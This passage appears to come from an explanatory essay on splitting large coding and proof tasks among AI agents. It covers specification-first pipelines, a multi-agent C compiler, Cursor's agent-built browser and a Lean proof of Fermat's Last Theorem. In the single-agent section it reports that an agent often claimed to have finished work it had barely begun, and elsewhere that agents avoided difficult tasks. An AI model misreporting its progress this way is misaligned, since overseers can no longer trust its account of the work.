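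With GPT-5.5, the average share of tests passed rose from 59.0% to 65.1%. The share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests tripled, from 5.5% to 16.5%. The three other models improved by 3 to 7 percentage points.

A written specification seems to help because an agent can lose track of what it has learned. One of the programs fills in text templates and offers many built-in functions. Working without SpecFirst, GPT-5.5 printed a list of the program's function groups early on. Six of those groups never came up again in the remaining 25 steps, and GPT-5.5 failed 126 tests because it left them out.

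The extra agent raised the average cost per program from $2.54 to $5.85, so some of the gain might come from more computation. Chen and colleagues reply that the agents without a specification always stopped on their own, usually after less than a fifth of the steps they were allowed. This shows that those agents didn't run out of steps, but not how they would have done if the prompt had told them to keep investigating.

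The researchers examined 50 of the remaining failed tests, from all four models, to find the causes. In 52%, the specification was right and the second agent didn't follow it. In 40%, the specification was at fault, most often because it described the behavior too loosely (26% of all the failures examined). For example, a specification might state that bad input causes an error without giving the error code, leaving the second agent to guess it. Voting among implementers could help when an agent doesn't follow a correct specification, but not when the specification is at fault.

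The format of the specification mattered little. On 50 programs, GPT-5.4-mini passed 55.9% of the tests without a specification, 60.7% with one in a format the agent chose, 61.7% with a stricter requirements format, and 62.6% with the six headings. *SpecCoder* (2026) reports gains on contest problems from a similar step, after training models to write a structured analysis of the requirements before the code.

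In SpecFirst, 40% of the failures came from the specification, even though the first agent could run the finished program whenever it was unsure. A decomposer can't do this when the program is new, because no finished version exists yet.

### Large programs built by many agents

In 2026, several companies had large teams of agents build whole programs. These projects show that splitting can work on a large scale, but their builders did not rely on every function having a correct contract.

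Tests made up most of the specification when 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates the language C into machine code. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports that they wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks in early 2026, for just under $20,000. The compiler can compile Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. Carlini made a few design decisions but specified no individual functions, and no agent acted as decomposer. Most of the human effort went into the tests, which Carlini writes had to be nearly perfect because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem.

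The agents also used the tests to divide the work. While hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, each agent could pick a different one to fix. That was no longer possible when the agents moved on to compiling Linux, because compiling Linux is a single test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini got around this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the system worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could hand more files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together although each worked when GCC compiled the other, and finding those pairs took a further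 search.

The compiler had an unusually complete specification before anyone started. C is decades old and has large test collections and a reference program that can give the right result for almost any input. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code, and Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes his verdict that it resembles a competent textbook implementation. Near the end of the project, though, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not fully fix this.

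Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had less to check against when its agents built a web browser. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines in about a week. Lin first let all the agents choose their own tasks using a shared file. Twenty agents then got about as much done as two or three, and they avoided the difficult jobs. In the later design, planners divided the work and could appoint more planners for parts of it, and workers each completed one task.

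Like the implementers in fine-grained decomposition, these workers knew nothing about the wider plan, but each had a full copy of the code and could look up how other parts behaved. When a worker finished, it sent its planner a report that included any concerns or departures from the task. A planner could therefore correct a bad task description after seeing the result, and the (pq)^n model doesn't account for such corrections.

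Cursor also stopped requiring every piece to be correct. According to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, requiring error-free code before each change nearly halted the project, because a single typo would set many agents working on the same fix. When Cursor accepted some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the number of errors stayed small and steady. Lin suggests a final clean-up before each release.

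Faults in the overall instructions were harder to fix. The instruction to implement the web's published standards was so broad that agents worked on features that hardly any website uses. Nobody had specified how fast the browser should be, so the agents neglected speed until Cursor added explicit requirements and time limits. The first version also ended up with a structure that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin calls "a failure of the initial specification".

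Adding more detail also caused problems. Lin found that agents given a list of specific things to do focused on the list and neglected everything else. Prohibitions such as "no partial implementations" worked better. Similarly, the Red Planet Labs trial went better once its decomposer stopped prescribing designs.

Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, called the agents' code "a tangle of spaghetti" with a design that could never support a real web engine (Buntz, 2026, *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*). The browser also used some existing components, including parts of Servo. Many agents working from a loose specification can evidently produce a large program that mostly runs, but its design may still be poor.

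A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, has since built an operating system from an empty folder by coordinating more than 1,000 agents for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen, permanent file storage and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. It is a prototype, and the article does not give the number of faults in the system.

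### Thirty thousand pieces with a check on each

The largest split was in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. They proved about 30,300 separate theorems and used 29,500 of them, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. If one false statement among those 29,500 could have ruined the result unnoticed, a 95% chance of success would have required each statement to have less than a 1 in 575,000 chance of being false.

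Lean removes that danger, because a false lemma remains unproved until an agent replaces it. A bad specification wastes time but leaves no hidden fault, whether the lemma is false or, like some of the 800 that the final proof left out, true but useless. The chance of success therefore no longer shrinks with every added piece.

In November, a larger team repeated the proof with less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 1,000 agents the final theorem, 59 intermediate statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. One agent led the others, and all shared a database of tasks and notes. They finished in 28.7 hours.

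The agents did much of the splitting themselves. iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian news report, says that about 750 agents worked on the hardest of the given statements. They divided it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, breaking up any that were too large to prove. This is strong evidence that models can specify thousands of small pieces when every specification is formal, a machine checks how the pieces fit together, and the goal is exact from the start. Most software projects don't start with an exact goal, and they often lack formal specifications and machine checking too.

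### One agent with the whole task

Splitting a task is worthwhile only if it works better than a single agent, which needs no contracts between pieces because it works with the whole task in context. Single agents are also improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. By that measure, the tasks that the leading models can complete have doubled in length every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

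METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a set of tasks that now includes much longer and more open-ended ones. It reports that the growth continues for some abilities and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. For instance, when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

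If models keep improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, they will get better at building large pieces sooner than at specifying small ones.

In direct comparisons such as CooperBench and ParallACT, a single agent has usually done better than several working together, although Xue and colleagues' teams with enforced contracts narrowly beat a single agent. One agent could attempt every task in these comparisons. Lin first tried to build the browser with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, but it lost track of its work and often said it had finished when it had barely begun. With later OpenAI models, one agent could build a simple browser, but Lin judged that a complete one would take it far too long.

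Even the newest models can't reliably complete whole tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

Splitting also becomes safer as single agents handle longer tasks, because each job needs fewer pieces. Suppose a program would take a person 800 hours, and a model can reliably build anything that would take a person eight hours. The decomposer must write 100 specifications, and at q = 0.99 the chance that all are right is 37%. If the model can handle 16-hour pieces, the decomposer needs only 50 specifications and the chance rises to 61%. With 64-hour pieces, it needs 13 and the chance is 88%. By this reasoning, a decomposer should make each piece as large as an implementer can reliably build. DecompRL's decomposer also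 drifted toward larger pieces during training.

Splitting a task can still save time, because a single agent does one thing at a time. Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of agents 11 days, and the second took 1,000 agents little more than one day. The second team also had a newer model and lemmas from the first proof, so the number of agents doesn't explain the whole difference. It could use so many agents because Lean checked each piece separately. Having 16 agents didn't help Carlini with Linux until he used GCC to give each one a different bug to find.
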